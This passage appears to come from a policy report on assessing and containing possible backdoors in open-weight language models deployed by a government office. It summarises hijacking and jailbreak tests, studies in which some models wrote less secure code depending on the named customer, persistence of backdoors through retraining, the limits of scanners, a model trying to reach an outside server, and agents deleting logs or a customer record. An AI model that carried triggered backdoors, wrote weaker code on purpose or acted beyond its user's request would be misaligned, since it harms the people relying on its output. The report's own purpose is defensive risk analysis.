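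The security tests covered agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. In jailbreaking, a user words a prompt to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

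CAISI's later evaluations have concentrated on capability. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in similar fields, plus abstract reasoning. CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers agent hijacking and the model's willingness to help with cyberattacks or answer sensitive biological questions. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only cyber capability and the safeguards against its misuse.

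None of the findings CAISI highlights from these evaluations comes from a search for backdoors. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cites a NIST finding that a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) is the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. This is also a measure of capability. The committees also warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

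The hijacking tests come closest to testing for hidden behavior, because they also involve text that makes a model act against its user. But hijacking exploits a model's general tendency to follow instructions, while a backdoor is behavior that a particular model learned in training, so a model that resists every known hijacking attempt can still have a backdoor.

The GLM-5.2 results also show how fixed tests can lead an assessor to overestimate a model's resistance to a determined adversary. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried ever succeeded against the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models.

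An agency can still use much of this work. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, as the agency would, so its results don't depend on filters in the developer's online service. But CAISI tested a compressed version, and an agency that runs a different one should repeat at least some of the tests. The evaluations can help an official judge whether the model is good enough for the task, how easily outsiders could manipulate it, and how it compares with alternatives, but not whether it has a hidden trigger.

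### Code security and the question of intent

Testers sometimes find conditional behavior when they guess the right topic. The best-known case comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike. The company gave 50 coding tasks to the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and varied only who the code was for. For example, a prompt might mention a financial institution in Taiwan, although this had no bearing on the task. Testing 121 variations of each task, with five attempts at each prompt, produced 30,250 responses. A second language model rated the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also rated.

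DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt named no customer or place, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app or online service cannot explain the results.

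The exact figures warrant caution. Each variation produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses, compared with an expected 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. With more than a hundred variations, a few would probably look significant by chance, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it corrected for this. But the effects appeared for topics the researchers had reason to suspect in advance, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

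Other companies have since reported similar behavior in other models. In May 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one US model. Its prompts were written as if by developers for a US defense contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defense contractor, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The summary of Booz Allen Hamilton's *What's in America's Code* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for a US government persona. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the increase was about 130%.

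The security company Hirundo also tested Qwen3-Coder and found a much smaller gap. Hirundo's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that apps for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. A Russian news report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), gives the absolute rates as 70% and 59%. Both tests point in the same direction, but the difference between 19% and 130% suggests that the effect's size depends heavily on the tasks and on how the testers count vulnerabilities.

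Hirundo also has a commercial interest, since it publishes a modified version of the model that it says closes the gap. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no third-party replication of Hirundo's result as of November 1. Neither company's test directly replicates CrowdStrike's, because the models and prompts were different. But both tests make it more plausible that a model's code can get worse depending on the customer, which is the part of CrowdStrike's finding that matters most to an agency.

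These results do not establish whether anyone intended the behavior, because a deliberate backdoor and an unintended effect of training could both produce them. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training a model to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which could then have spread to unrelated tasks, including code.

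Luria reports that the gap disappeared after Hirundo removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. If so, the cause lies in the weights and is somehow connected to political training. That fits CrowdStrike's explanation well, but the developer could still have wanted the side effect. To determine whether it was intended, investigators would need training records, internal messages or a pattern too specific to arise by accident, such as a flaw that only one party could exploit.

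The same difficulty arose in the dispute over the Qwen model's attempt to contact Beijing. Outside researchers argued that the model had probably learned to save files to Alibaba's servers by default because Alibaba had trained it in practice environments that routinely stored files there. "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation," said Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*.

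For the case-file office, a weakened summary would do the same harm whether or not someone planned it, but intent affects what the office should expect elsewhere in the model. An accidental bias would probably affect a range of related topics and shift the averages, which testers can detect if they guess the topic. Someone who planted a backdoor could have tied it to a single phrase and would have a reason to hide it well. The office therefore cannot treat finding a political bias as evidence that it has found the model's worst behavior.

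The office can, however, use CrowdStrike's method. Staff could take a set of real files, change only the name of the company under investigation, and compare which facts the model leaves out. If 19% of summaries normally had a flaw and a particular name raised this to 27%, the office would need roughly 400 summaries with each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is practical for a few dozen names that matter to the office's work, but the results apply only to the names tested.

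## Estimating likelihood and impact after a clean audit

The assessor can give the official a bound on accidental failures, a clean scan and some comparisons between company names. Staff still have to turn these results into a level of risk that the official can weigh against the summarizer's benefits. The usual method comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30, 2012). For a hidden backdoor, the rating this method produces depends more on the assessor's assumptions than on the test results.

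### NIST's risk model

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. For an attack, staff first rate the adversary's capability (its expertise and resources), intent (what it wants to achieve and how much it cares about staying hidden), and targeting (how specifically it has singled out the organization). They use these ratings to rate the likelihood that the adversary will start the attack. They then rate the likelihood that the attack, once started, will do harm, given the system's weaknesses and safeguards. They combine these two likelihoods into an overall likelihood, then combine that with the impact to get the level of risk.

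All of these ratings use the same five levels, each with a range of scores out of 100: very low (0–4), low (5–20), moderate (21–79), high (80–95) and very high (96–100). For accidents, staff can estimate frequency from past events without having to judge anyone's motives. For example, a type of error that happens between one and ten times a year has a moderate likelihood.

NIST supplies sample tables for combining the ratings but lets each organization set its own rules. It also cautions that its likelihood scores are not probabilities in the strict sense. Assessors assign them using the available evidence, experience and expert judgment.

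### The ratings for a planted backdoor

Suppose the office worries that the developer trained the model to leave out certain facts when a trigger appears. Staff might fill in the risk model as follows.

| Entry | Possible rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | Mostly evidence: researchers plant backdoors with published methods, and the developer controlled the training |
| Intent | Very low to high | Judgment: the office does not know what the developer or its government wanted |
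| Targeting | Low | Judgment: the developer released the model to everyone, but a trigger could single out one agency |
| Likelihood that the developer planted a backdoor | Low | Judgment, based on the three entries above |
| Likelihood of harm if it did | Very high | Part evidence, part judgment: planted backdoors work reliably, but the trigger may never appear in the office's files |
| Impact | High | Mostly evidence: the office knows what the files contain and how investigators use the summaries |

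The evidence that backdoors work reliably comes from experiments. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned training examples then teach it to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor makes the model agree on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

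The targeting scale fits open-weight models poorly. NIST reserves a high rating for an adversary that uses reconnaissance to persistently pursue a specific organization. A developer that publishes a model does not have to pursue anyone, because agencies download the model themselves and the victims can be determined later by the trigger. The low rating in the table is therefore a poor measure of the danger to the office.

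Staff have the best evidence for capability and impact and the least for intent. Intent matters most here because many developers could plant a backdoor, but few may want to.

### How one audit can support three levels of risk

In NIST's sample table, a low likelihood of attack and a very high likelihood of harm give a moderate overall likelihood. Combined with a high impact, this makes the risk moderate.

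The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* points out a logical error in that table, which can rate a successful attack as more likely than an attack. If the chance that the developer planted a backdoor is at most 20%, the chance that it planted one that does harm cannot be higher. Multiplying the two ranges, as the institute proposes, gives a low overall likelihood and a low risk. The institute promotes a rival method, but its objection is sound. NIST's caution that the scores are not probabilities is only a partial defense, since an official would expect "moderate" to mean the same thing throughout the assessment.

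Another NIST rule is more dangerous after a clean audit. If staff have identified no vulnerability or predisposing condition for an event, NIST gives it "a very low likelihood of resulting in adverse impacts" and says they need not consider it further in the current assessment. This saves time when a good scanner has found no flaw in a server. But staff could stop considering a backdoor in the model because their tests found none, even though those tests could easily have missed one.

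The office can avoid this within NIST's terms by recording its reliance on an unverifiable model as a predisposing condition, which keeps the backdoor in the assessment. A predisposing condition is a feature of the system or its surroundings that makes harm more or less likely, and NIST's examples include the use of specific products.

NIST describes a range of ways to set the likelihood of advanced persistent threat events when evidence is poor. At one end, an organization assumes the event is certain to happen in the foreseeable future, which would make the office's risk high. At the other, it assumes an event nobody has observed is unlikely. The second assumption works better for earthquakes than for backdoors, because whoever plants a backdoor tries to hide it.

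The same test results can support a low, moderate or high rating, depending on the assumptions behind it. NIST asks organizations to state their assumptions and lets them report a range instead of a single value. A range from low to high, with the assumption behind each end, would be more useful to the official than a rating of "moderate", which the official could mistake for an audit finding.

### What a clean scan changes

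Bayes' rule shows how much a clean scan should lower the probability of a backdoor. Let p be the probability before the scan (the prior), s the share of backdoored models that the scanner detects, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The probability after a clean scan (the posterior) is:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the model has a backdoor and passes the audit, and the denominator is the chance that it passes with or without a backdoor.

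Suppose that 5% of models have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 30% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Of 10,000 models, 500 would have a backdoor, and 350 of these would pass the scan. Of the 9,500 clean models, 9,025 would pass. A model that passed would have a 350 in 9,375 chance of containing a backdoor, or about 3.7%. If the scanner detected 90% of backdoors, only 50 backdoored models would pass, and the probability would fall to about 0.6%.

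These inputs are illustrative. The table shows how the result changes with the prior when f stays at 5%.

| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan, s = 30% | After a clean scan, s = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 2.6% |

A pass from the weaker scanner does little to change an official's estimate, whether the official began by thinking a backdoor unlikely or had serious doubts. The false-alarm rate matters less unless it is high. If the scanner flagged 30% of clean models as well as 30% of backdoored ones, a pass would leave a 5% probability unchanged. An office that used Tanveer's scanner could not apply the formula, because that scanner did not pass any model.

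The largest problem is the detection rate, s, because researchers can measure it only for backdoors they know how to make. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoors planted with known methods and none of those planted with new ones. If only a third of real backdoors used known methods, the scanner would detect 30% of them overall. In the example with 10,000 models, about 333 of the 350 backdoored models that passed would contain the new kind. A second scanner built to find the known kind would add almost nothing, even if its published results were excellent.

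Even for known methods, detection depends on assumptions about the attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, the scanner that won the program's two rounds on large language models. BAIT searches for the attacker's intended output by trying every token in the vocabulary as the start of that output and checking whether the model continues with unusual certainty. The mathematical argument for this method holds under specific assumptions about how the attacker trained the backdoor, and according to the report, the scanner can miss the intended output in practice.

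NIST's five levels can also exaggerate the effect of a weak scan. If staff used the probabilities as scores, the 5% before the scan would count as low and the 3.7% after it, rounded to 4, as very low. In NIST's sample tables, when the likelihood of harm is very high and the impact is high, that drop lowers the risk from moderate to low. A clean result from a scanner that missed 70% of backdoors would have changed the official rating, so staff should report the probabilities along with the level.

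### The missing prior

No expert appears to have published an estimate of p, the probability that a major open-weight model contains a planted backdoor. The existing evidence is mostly negative. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) says that the journalist Viola Zhou reported this finding for Rest of World in August 2026. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* notes that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors.

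This record is a reason to avoid a very high prior, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose researchers had examined 30 major models and had a 30% chance of finding a backdoor in any model that had one. Finding none would still be compatible with backdoors in up to about 32% of such models, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound.

Arguments about motive do not settle how likely a backdoor is either. A developer caught planting one could lose customers worldwide, which is a strong reason not to try. But a government might value access to foreign agencies more than a company's sales, and a narrow trigger would reduce the chance of discovery. CrowdStrike's results do not help because they leave open whether there was intent.

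Gradient Flow argues that Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek pose fundamentally the same technical security challenges as the US models Llama and Gemma. In Bayes' rule, this argument concerns s and f, which depend on the scanner and the type of backdoor rather than the developer's nationality. It does not show that p is the same for every developer. An agency may reasonably choose a higher p for one developer than another, but it should record this as a judgment about the developer, not as a test result.

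### Deciding without reliable odds

Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can calculate them. A contest on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is an example of known odds. In July 2026, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 for finding a backdoor hidden in one of seven small models. One model was a teaching example that openly disclosed its behavior, and five were decoys, so someone who picked one of the six undisclosed models at random would have a one in six chance of getting the backdoor. The organizer says every open-source scanner tested passed the models as clean. If this unverified claim is right, a clean scan leaves the chance at one in six.

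The office has no such count. It faces deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or how to calculate them. Three kinds of rule can still help it decide systematically.

Suppose the summarizer saves $2 million a year and a backdoor would cause $20 million of damage within the year. An official who trusted the probabilities would accept the system if the chance of a backdoor was below 10%. At 3.7%, the expected loss is about $750,000, well below the savings.

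Under a worst-case bound, the official assumes that the backdoor exists and will work, and asks whether the agency could bear the result. In the example, the official would refuse, because $20 million exceeds $2 million. This rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when the harm would be irreversible, such as the death of an exposed informant. But it ignores evidence that a backdoor is unlikely. Applied consistently, it would also rule out most models from trusted developers and much ordinary software.

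**Robustness across priors.** The official looks for a choice that remains acceptable under every plausible prior. If priors from 0.1% to 20% are plausible, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result from the weaker scanner is between 0.07% and 15.6%. Using the model without restrictions fails this test because the top of that range is above 10%. If the office could restrict the system so that a backdoor would cause at most $5 million of damage, but doing so reduced the savings to $1.5 million, the system would be worth running at any probability below 30%, which covers the whole range. Following this rule would cost $500,000 in savings, with no benefit if the model is harmless. The result also depends on who chooses the range of priors, since an official can get almost any answer by making it narrow or wide enough.

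Under a precautionary approach, the agency refuses the model until someone provides good evidence that it is safe. This protects the agency while better evidence may be on the way, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the model. In the meantime, the agency gives up $2 million a year and still runs the risk that tired investigators will overlook facts. Testing can never meet the burden of proof for an unverifiable model, so a temporary refusal becomes permanent unless the agency specifies other evidence it would accept, such as full training records.

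For most systems, robustness is probably the best of these rules, because the office can often reduce the damage but can do little to improve its estimate of p. NIST's model supports this approach because, under it, the risk from a single event is typically no higher than the event's impact. That limit may fail when many systems break down at once. Where even a restricted system could cause irreparable harm, the worst-case rule is safer.

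### The comparison with ordinary software

The strongest objection to treating models as a special case is that officials routinely authorize software with unknown flaws. Every large operating system contains undiscovered vulnerabilities, and attackers sometimes exploit such flaws before the vendor learns of them. If the mere possibility of an undiscovered weakness were a reason to refuse authorization, agencies could run almost no software.

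One reply is that intent changes the estimate. NIST lists vulnerabilities caused by weaknesses in programming languages and development environments as non-adversarial events, and supply chain attacks as adversarial ones. An attacker has to discover an accidental flaw, which may be useless, whereas someone who plants a backdoor knows where it is and has designed it for a purpose. Agencies also don't know which accidental flaws remain in an operating system, but they know from long experience roughly how often vendors disclose new ones and how often attackers exploit them. No comparable record exists for backdoors in models.

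However, this reply applies only if someone planted a backdoor, and the office does not know whether anyone did. Other software can also contain deliberate backdoors. In 2024, an engineer discovered that a trusted volunteer had planted one in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Officials who authorize Linux servers accept some risk of this kind too.

Other users' experience is less informative when a model misbehaves only on a trigger. When a million people use a program for years, crashes and complaints reveal many of its ordinary faults, but the same people could use a model without ever entering its trigger. The difference is one of degree, because attackers also exploit conventional flaws with inputs that normal users would never type, and some of those flaws go unnoticed for years.

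The lack of a patch is a more lasting difference from conventional software. When someone finds a trigger in a model, the office can block that phrase or retrain the model, but it cannot confirm that no other trigger remains. NIST's severity scale puts a vulnerability in the highest category if it is exposed, could have severe effects and has no identifiable remedy. The office can still replace the whole model, perhaps within a day if it has kept its old search tool. The lack of a patch matters much more to an agency that can no longer work without the model.

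The objection therefore defeats a general rule that officials must refuse any model with undetectable flaws. It is also convincing for accidental conditional behavior, such as a political bias that weakens some summaries, which staff can treat much like any other software defect. But it does not justify giving a possible backdoor the same likelihood rating as an undiscovered bug in an operating system. An agency can base the bug's rating on decades of experience, but its rating for the backdoor depends mainly on what it believes about the developer.

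## Limiting what the model can reach and do

Staff can estimate the damage a backdoor could do more reliably than the chance that one exists, and they can also limit that damage. They therefore ask how much harm the model could do in this particular system, rather than whether it is safe. They assume that the summarizer will act against the office at the worst moment, then list the files it could read, the records it could change, the places it could send data and the people who would act on its output.

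An assessor can test much of this list. If the office claims that the model cannot reach the internet, the assessor can try to open a connection from the same machine. The assessor does not need to know a backdoor's trigger to run this test, because a firewall blocks the connection whether or not the model is backdoored.

Government guidance supports this approach. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners published advice on running AI systems that someone else developed (CISA, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024). The Australian Signals Directorate (2024), one of the partners, says the advice applies most to organizations that run such systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in high-threat, high-value environments. The case-file office fits this description well.

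The Australian Signals Directorate wrote a newer guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It covers AI agents, systems in which a model plans and acts using software tools. The agencies advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize containment and reversibility over efficiency.

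One of the guide's prerequisites is that organizations only use components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". A strict reading would exclude every large language model, which the agencies cannot have intended in a guide to deploying them. They add that the risks include a component's external effects and the processes it may set off. A workable reading is that the owner must understand what the model can affect, even if nobody understands its weights.

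### What SAFE-AI recommends against backdoors

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has tried to connect AI threats to SP 800-53, NIST's control catalog. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) lists the threats, assigns controls to each and describes the residual risk. It identifies 100 relevant controls and sorts them by whether they apply to the system's environment, AI platform, model or data.

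For backdoor insertion, Kressel and colleagues assign four controls to the model itself: protection of stored information (SC-28), malicious code protection (SI-3), monitoring (SI-4) and integrity checks (SI-7). SC-28 and SI-7 guard against tampering, so they do not protect against a backdoor that the developer trained into the weights. For model poisoning, they assign only supply chain controls (SR-3), and they warn that attacks may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing.

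The controls that would limit a backdoor's damage are listed under threats other than backdoors. Least privilege (AC-6) and least functionality (CM-7) appear under "excessive agency", where an AI component has more permissions, functions or freedom than its task requires. Boundary protection (SC-7) appears under data poisoning, and control over where information flows (AC-4) under the disclosure of sensitive information. An office that consulted only the entry on backdoors could scan and monitor the model without reducing its access. Staff should therefore also look up each harm a backdoor could cause.

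### Blocking routes to data and systems

For the case-file system, the most effective measure against data theft is to give the model no outbound network connection. The summarizer only has to receive a file and return text to the reader's screen, so the host can refuse all other traffic. The model then cannot send a file over the network, whatever triggers it to try. In Cohere's test, the Qwen model's attempt to contact Beijing failed because it had no outbound connection.

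Data could still leave by indirect routes. For example, a summary might contain the web address of an image, and a reader's computer that loads images automatically could send out data as part of the request. The office can prevent this by displaying summaries as plain text. An employee might also email an outsider a summary in which the model had hidden data, but this would leak far less than an open connection.

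**Least privilege** limits the model's ability to delete or alter records. The summarizer needs permission to read one file at a time, but not to edit files, delete them or search the whole database. If it requests a deletion, the database rejects the request. The host has to enforce these limits because a backdoored model could ignore a written instruction not to delete anything.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an organization that grants an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agent has no backdoor and does only what the user asked, but narrower permissions would have prevented the damage. The agencies also recommend checking permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval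 that the system granted at startup and never reviewed.

**Separation from sensitive data** limits what a leak could reveal. The office can start a new session for each file, so details from one case cannot appear in the summary of another. It can also replace informants' names with codes before the model reads a file, and have the host restore them afterwards. A leak during one session would then expose only one file, without the informants' names.

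This protection depends on leaving the weights unchanged. Kressel and colleagues point out that a local model cannot leak sensitive information from earlier use if that use did not change the model. But if the office trains the model on its case files, someone may be able to extract details by asking the right questions. The office would then have to protect the weights as carefully as the files.

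### Checking, approving and recording what the model does

**Automated output checks** limit harm from content that another program might execute or load. A short program can reject any summary that contains links, code or invisible characters. The office can also require a page reference for every statement, in line with the agencies' advice that agents show where key parts of a response came from. These references make invented facts easier to catch, but they don't help with omissions, such as a payment left out of the summary.

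**Human approval** holds each irreversible action until a person agrees to it. The agencies recommend it for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The approver must be able to see what the action will do. If an agent asks to delete 40 duplicate files, the approval screen should show the files themselves, because the agent's description could be false.

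A **second, independent tool** reduces the share of bad outputs that reach a reader. It could be a model from another developer, or a conventional program that lists every payment above $10,000 in a file and flags those missing from the model's summary. If the tool misses 20% of omissions, and its misses are unrelated to the model's failures, one in five bad summaries gets through. Two language models may not be independent, because they can share training data or be derived from the same older model. The payment program avoids this problem, and staff can read its code, but it checks only the kinds of facts someone thought to include.

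**Logging** does not prevent the first failure, but it can shorten the time that harm continues and help the office repair it. If the host saves every input and summary, staff who later learn of a trigger can search for it, find the affected cases and redo the summaries. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to the logs so that an agent cannot erase its traces. They also warn that agents' logs can be long and repetitive, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. For agents used in cyber defense, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests logs, alerts and a way to halt the agent.

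### Harm within the permitted task

A firewall can block a forbidden connection without checking whether the data is harmful. But containment is poor at limiting harms such as a summary that leaves out an incriminating payment. A firewall cannot distinguish that summary from a good one, because the model needs the same file, permissions and screen to produce either.

| Task | Harm within the task | What containment still prevents | What might reveal the harm |
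|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A subtle security flaw | The model cannot install the code itself | A separate security review, or a scanner for known types of flaws |
| Summarizing files | Missing or slanted facts | The model cannot change the original file | A comparison with the file, or an independent list of key facts |
| Screening security alerts | Dismissal of a real attack | The model cannot turn off the sensors | A second detector, or regular checks of dismissed alerts |

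Flawed code is particularly hard to contain because it leaves the model's environment when an engineer installs it elsewhere. It then runs with the permissions of the new system, so the restrictions on the model no longer limit what it can do. In the tests by CrowdStrike and others, the models that wrote weaker code for certain customers did not need network access to do so.

Even without a backdoor, an agent can cause harm while doing a legitimate task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request and could not undo the change. In its notice about the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, and that individuals use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

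The office can still limit harm within the task by limiting how much people rely on the output. An omission from a summary mainly causes delay if investigators use the summary only to decide which pages to read first and must read the whole file before closing a case. But if they may close a case on the summary alone, a single omission could end an investigation. A rule against closing cases this way would protect the office better than any change to the firewall, but would also reduce the time the summarizer saves.

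### Why human review weakens with volume

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to compare a summary with its file. Reviewing all 50,000 summaries a year would take nearly 17,000 hours, the work of more than nine full-time employees. They would have to read every file, which the summarizer was supposed to make unnecessary.

The office could instead review a random 2% of the summaries, which is 1,000 a year. This would give a fair picture of common errors. But if a trigger affected only five files a year, the chance that the sample contained any of them would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

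Reviewers also overlook more errors when errors are rare, because people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The 30% miss rate is not a direct estimate for the office, because looking for a tool differs from checking a summary. The experiment also varied how rare the tools were, not how many images people had to check. But a fixed number of bad summaries becomes rarer as volume grows. Five are 1% of 500 summaries but only 0.01% of 50,000. If reviewers missed 30% of the bad summaries they saw, the chance of catching at least one of the five in the office's sample would fall to about 7%.

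The office can partly counteract this by inserting summaries with known errors into the reviewers' work, so that reviewers regularly find something and the office learns how much they miss. It can also have them concentrate on decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as closing a case. The same weakness appears when people approve an agent's actions, since someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a day may hardly read the next one.

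### Further training to remove a backdoor

Containment leaves a backdoor in place. An office that has the model's weights could instead try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. But training mainly corrects behavior the model shows on those examples. If none of them contains the trigger, the bad behavior doesn't appear, so training has nothing to correct and the backdoor may survive.

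In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present, and the behavior persisted through safety training, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after researchers trained the model on an unrelated task, classifying news articles. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that was never backdoored, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

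The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on older models, some backdoors became nearly ineffective after one round of retraining while others survived several rounds.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It tests a procedure that does not require knowing the original trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as a side effect. The researchers planted the original backdoors themselves in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model run as an agent. The triggers included locations and languages, and the harmful actions included transferring money and deleting files.

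In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other runs, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action, so an office that stopped after this first step could make matters worse. After the full procedure, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the researchers had planted several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the full procedure still suppressed 19 of 21. Even after successful removal, they found traces inside the network suggesting that the model still recognized the trigger.

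If the procedure removed 35 of every 40 backdoors, it would lower a 3.7% probability of a backdoor to about 0.5%. But the office could not count on that rate. Huang and colleagues tested only one model, and they did not design their backdoors to survive further training, though a determined adversary might. Unlike the researchers, the office could not check whether the procedure had worked, because it would not know the original trigger. The procedure can also make the model less useful. In one version, the success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. The office would also have to repeat its earlier tests, because the procedure changes the model's weights.

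Further training may therefore justify a somewhat lower likelihood rating, but it does not limit the damage if the backdoor survives. It is best used alongside containment, not as a reason to relax it.

### What the restrictions cost

Each restriction makes the model less useful. The summarizer is almost as useful without an outbound connection. Limiting it to one file at a time reduces its usefulness more, because it can no longer detect that the same bank account appears in two cases. If names are replaced with codes, it might not identify a suspect as a well-known public official.

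These limits reduce the usefulness of agents the most, because much of an agent's value lies in acting without supervision. An agent that follows up leads might need to search databases, visit websites and run code. It cannot check a company's website without a network connection, and if it has no write access, an employee has to enter its results. If someone has to approve every step, the agent works at that person's pace. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An office that followed this advice would not let an agent handle its case files.

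The agencies also recommend giving an agent little access at first and expanding it as the organization gains experience. This approach works reasonably well for accidental faults, many of which show up in use, but not for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has entered. Therefore, before each expansion, the office should ask what harm the new access would make possible, however good the agent's record is.

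In the earlier cost example, the restricted system does better on average when the probability of a backdoor, p, is above about 3.3%. The expected yearly benefit (savings minus expected damage) in millions of dollars is 2 − 20p without restrictions and 1.5 − 5p with them, assuming the restricted system's damage reaches its $5 million limit.

If p is 3.7%, the restrictions are just worth their cost. If p is 0.6%, they reduce the expected benefit by about $410,000 a year, which is the price of protection against a wrong estimate of p. The office can choose each restriction separately. Blocking the summarizer's outbound traffic and protecting its logs cost so little that they make sense even if a backdoor is very unlikely. Coded names and manual review cost more and need a stronger reason, such as files that name informants. For an agent, the restrictions needed to keep possible damage bearable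 may remove most of the savings, in which case the office would do better to keep its old search tool.

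## Transferring the risk to vendors, hosts and insurers

In the earlier example, a backdoor in the case-file system could cause up to $5 million of damage even with tight restrictions. The agency might look to the model's developer, the company that hosts it, or an insurer to pay for that damage.

Vendors, hosts and insurers could take over only the financial loss. If the system exposed an informant, $5 million might pay for his relocation and a new investigation, but it would not make his name secret again. The agency head also keeps the legal duty, even for systems that a contractor runs.

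### What the developer promises

Chinese developers mostly release their models under short standard licenses that give users broad rights but almost no guarantees. DeepSeek used the standard MIT license for its V3 model, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. That license provides the software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for damages. Z.ai chose the same license for GLM-4.5. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Kimi K2, has the same warranty disclaimer and adds only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name.

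Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 license, which, like the MIT license, disclaims warranties and liability. Apache 2.0 makes an exception where the law requires liability, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts, and planting a backdoor would be deliberate. Many courts would also not let a developer use the MIT license to disclaim liability for its own fraud. An agency might therefore have a claim against a developer that planted a backdoor, but probably not against one whose training accidentally produced a bias.

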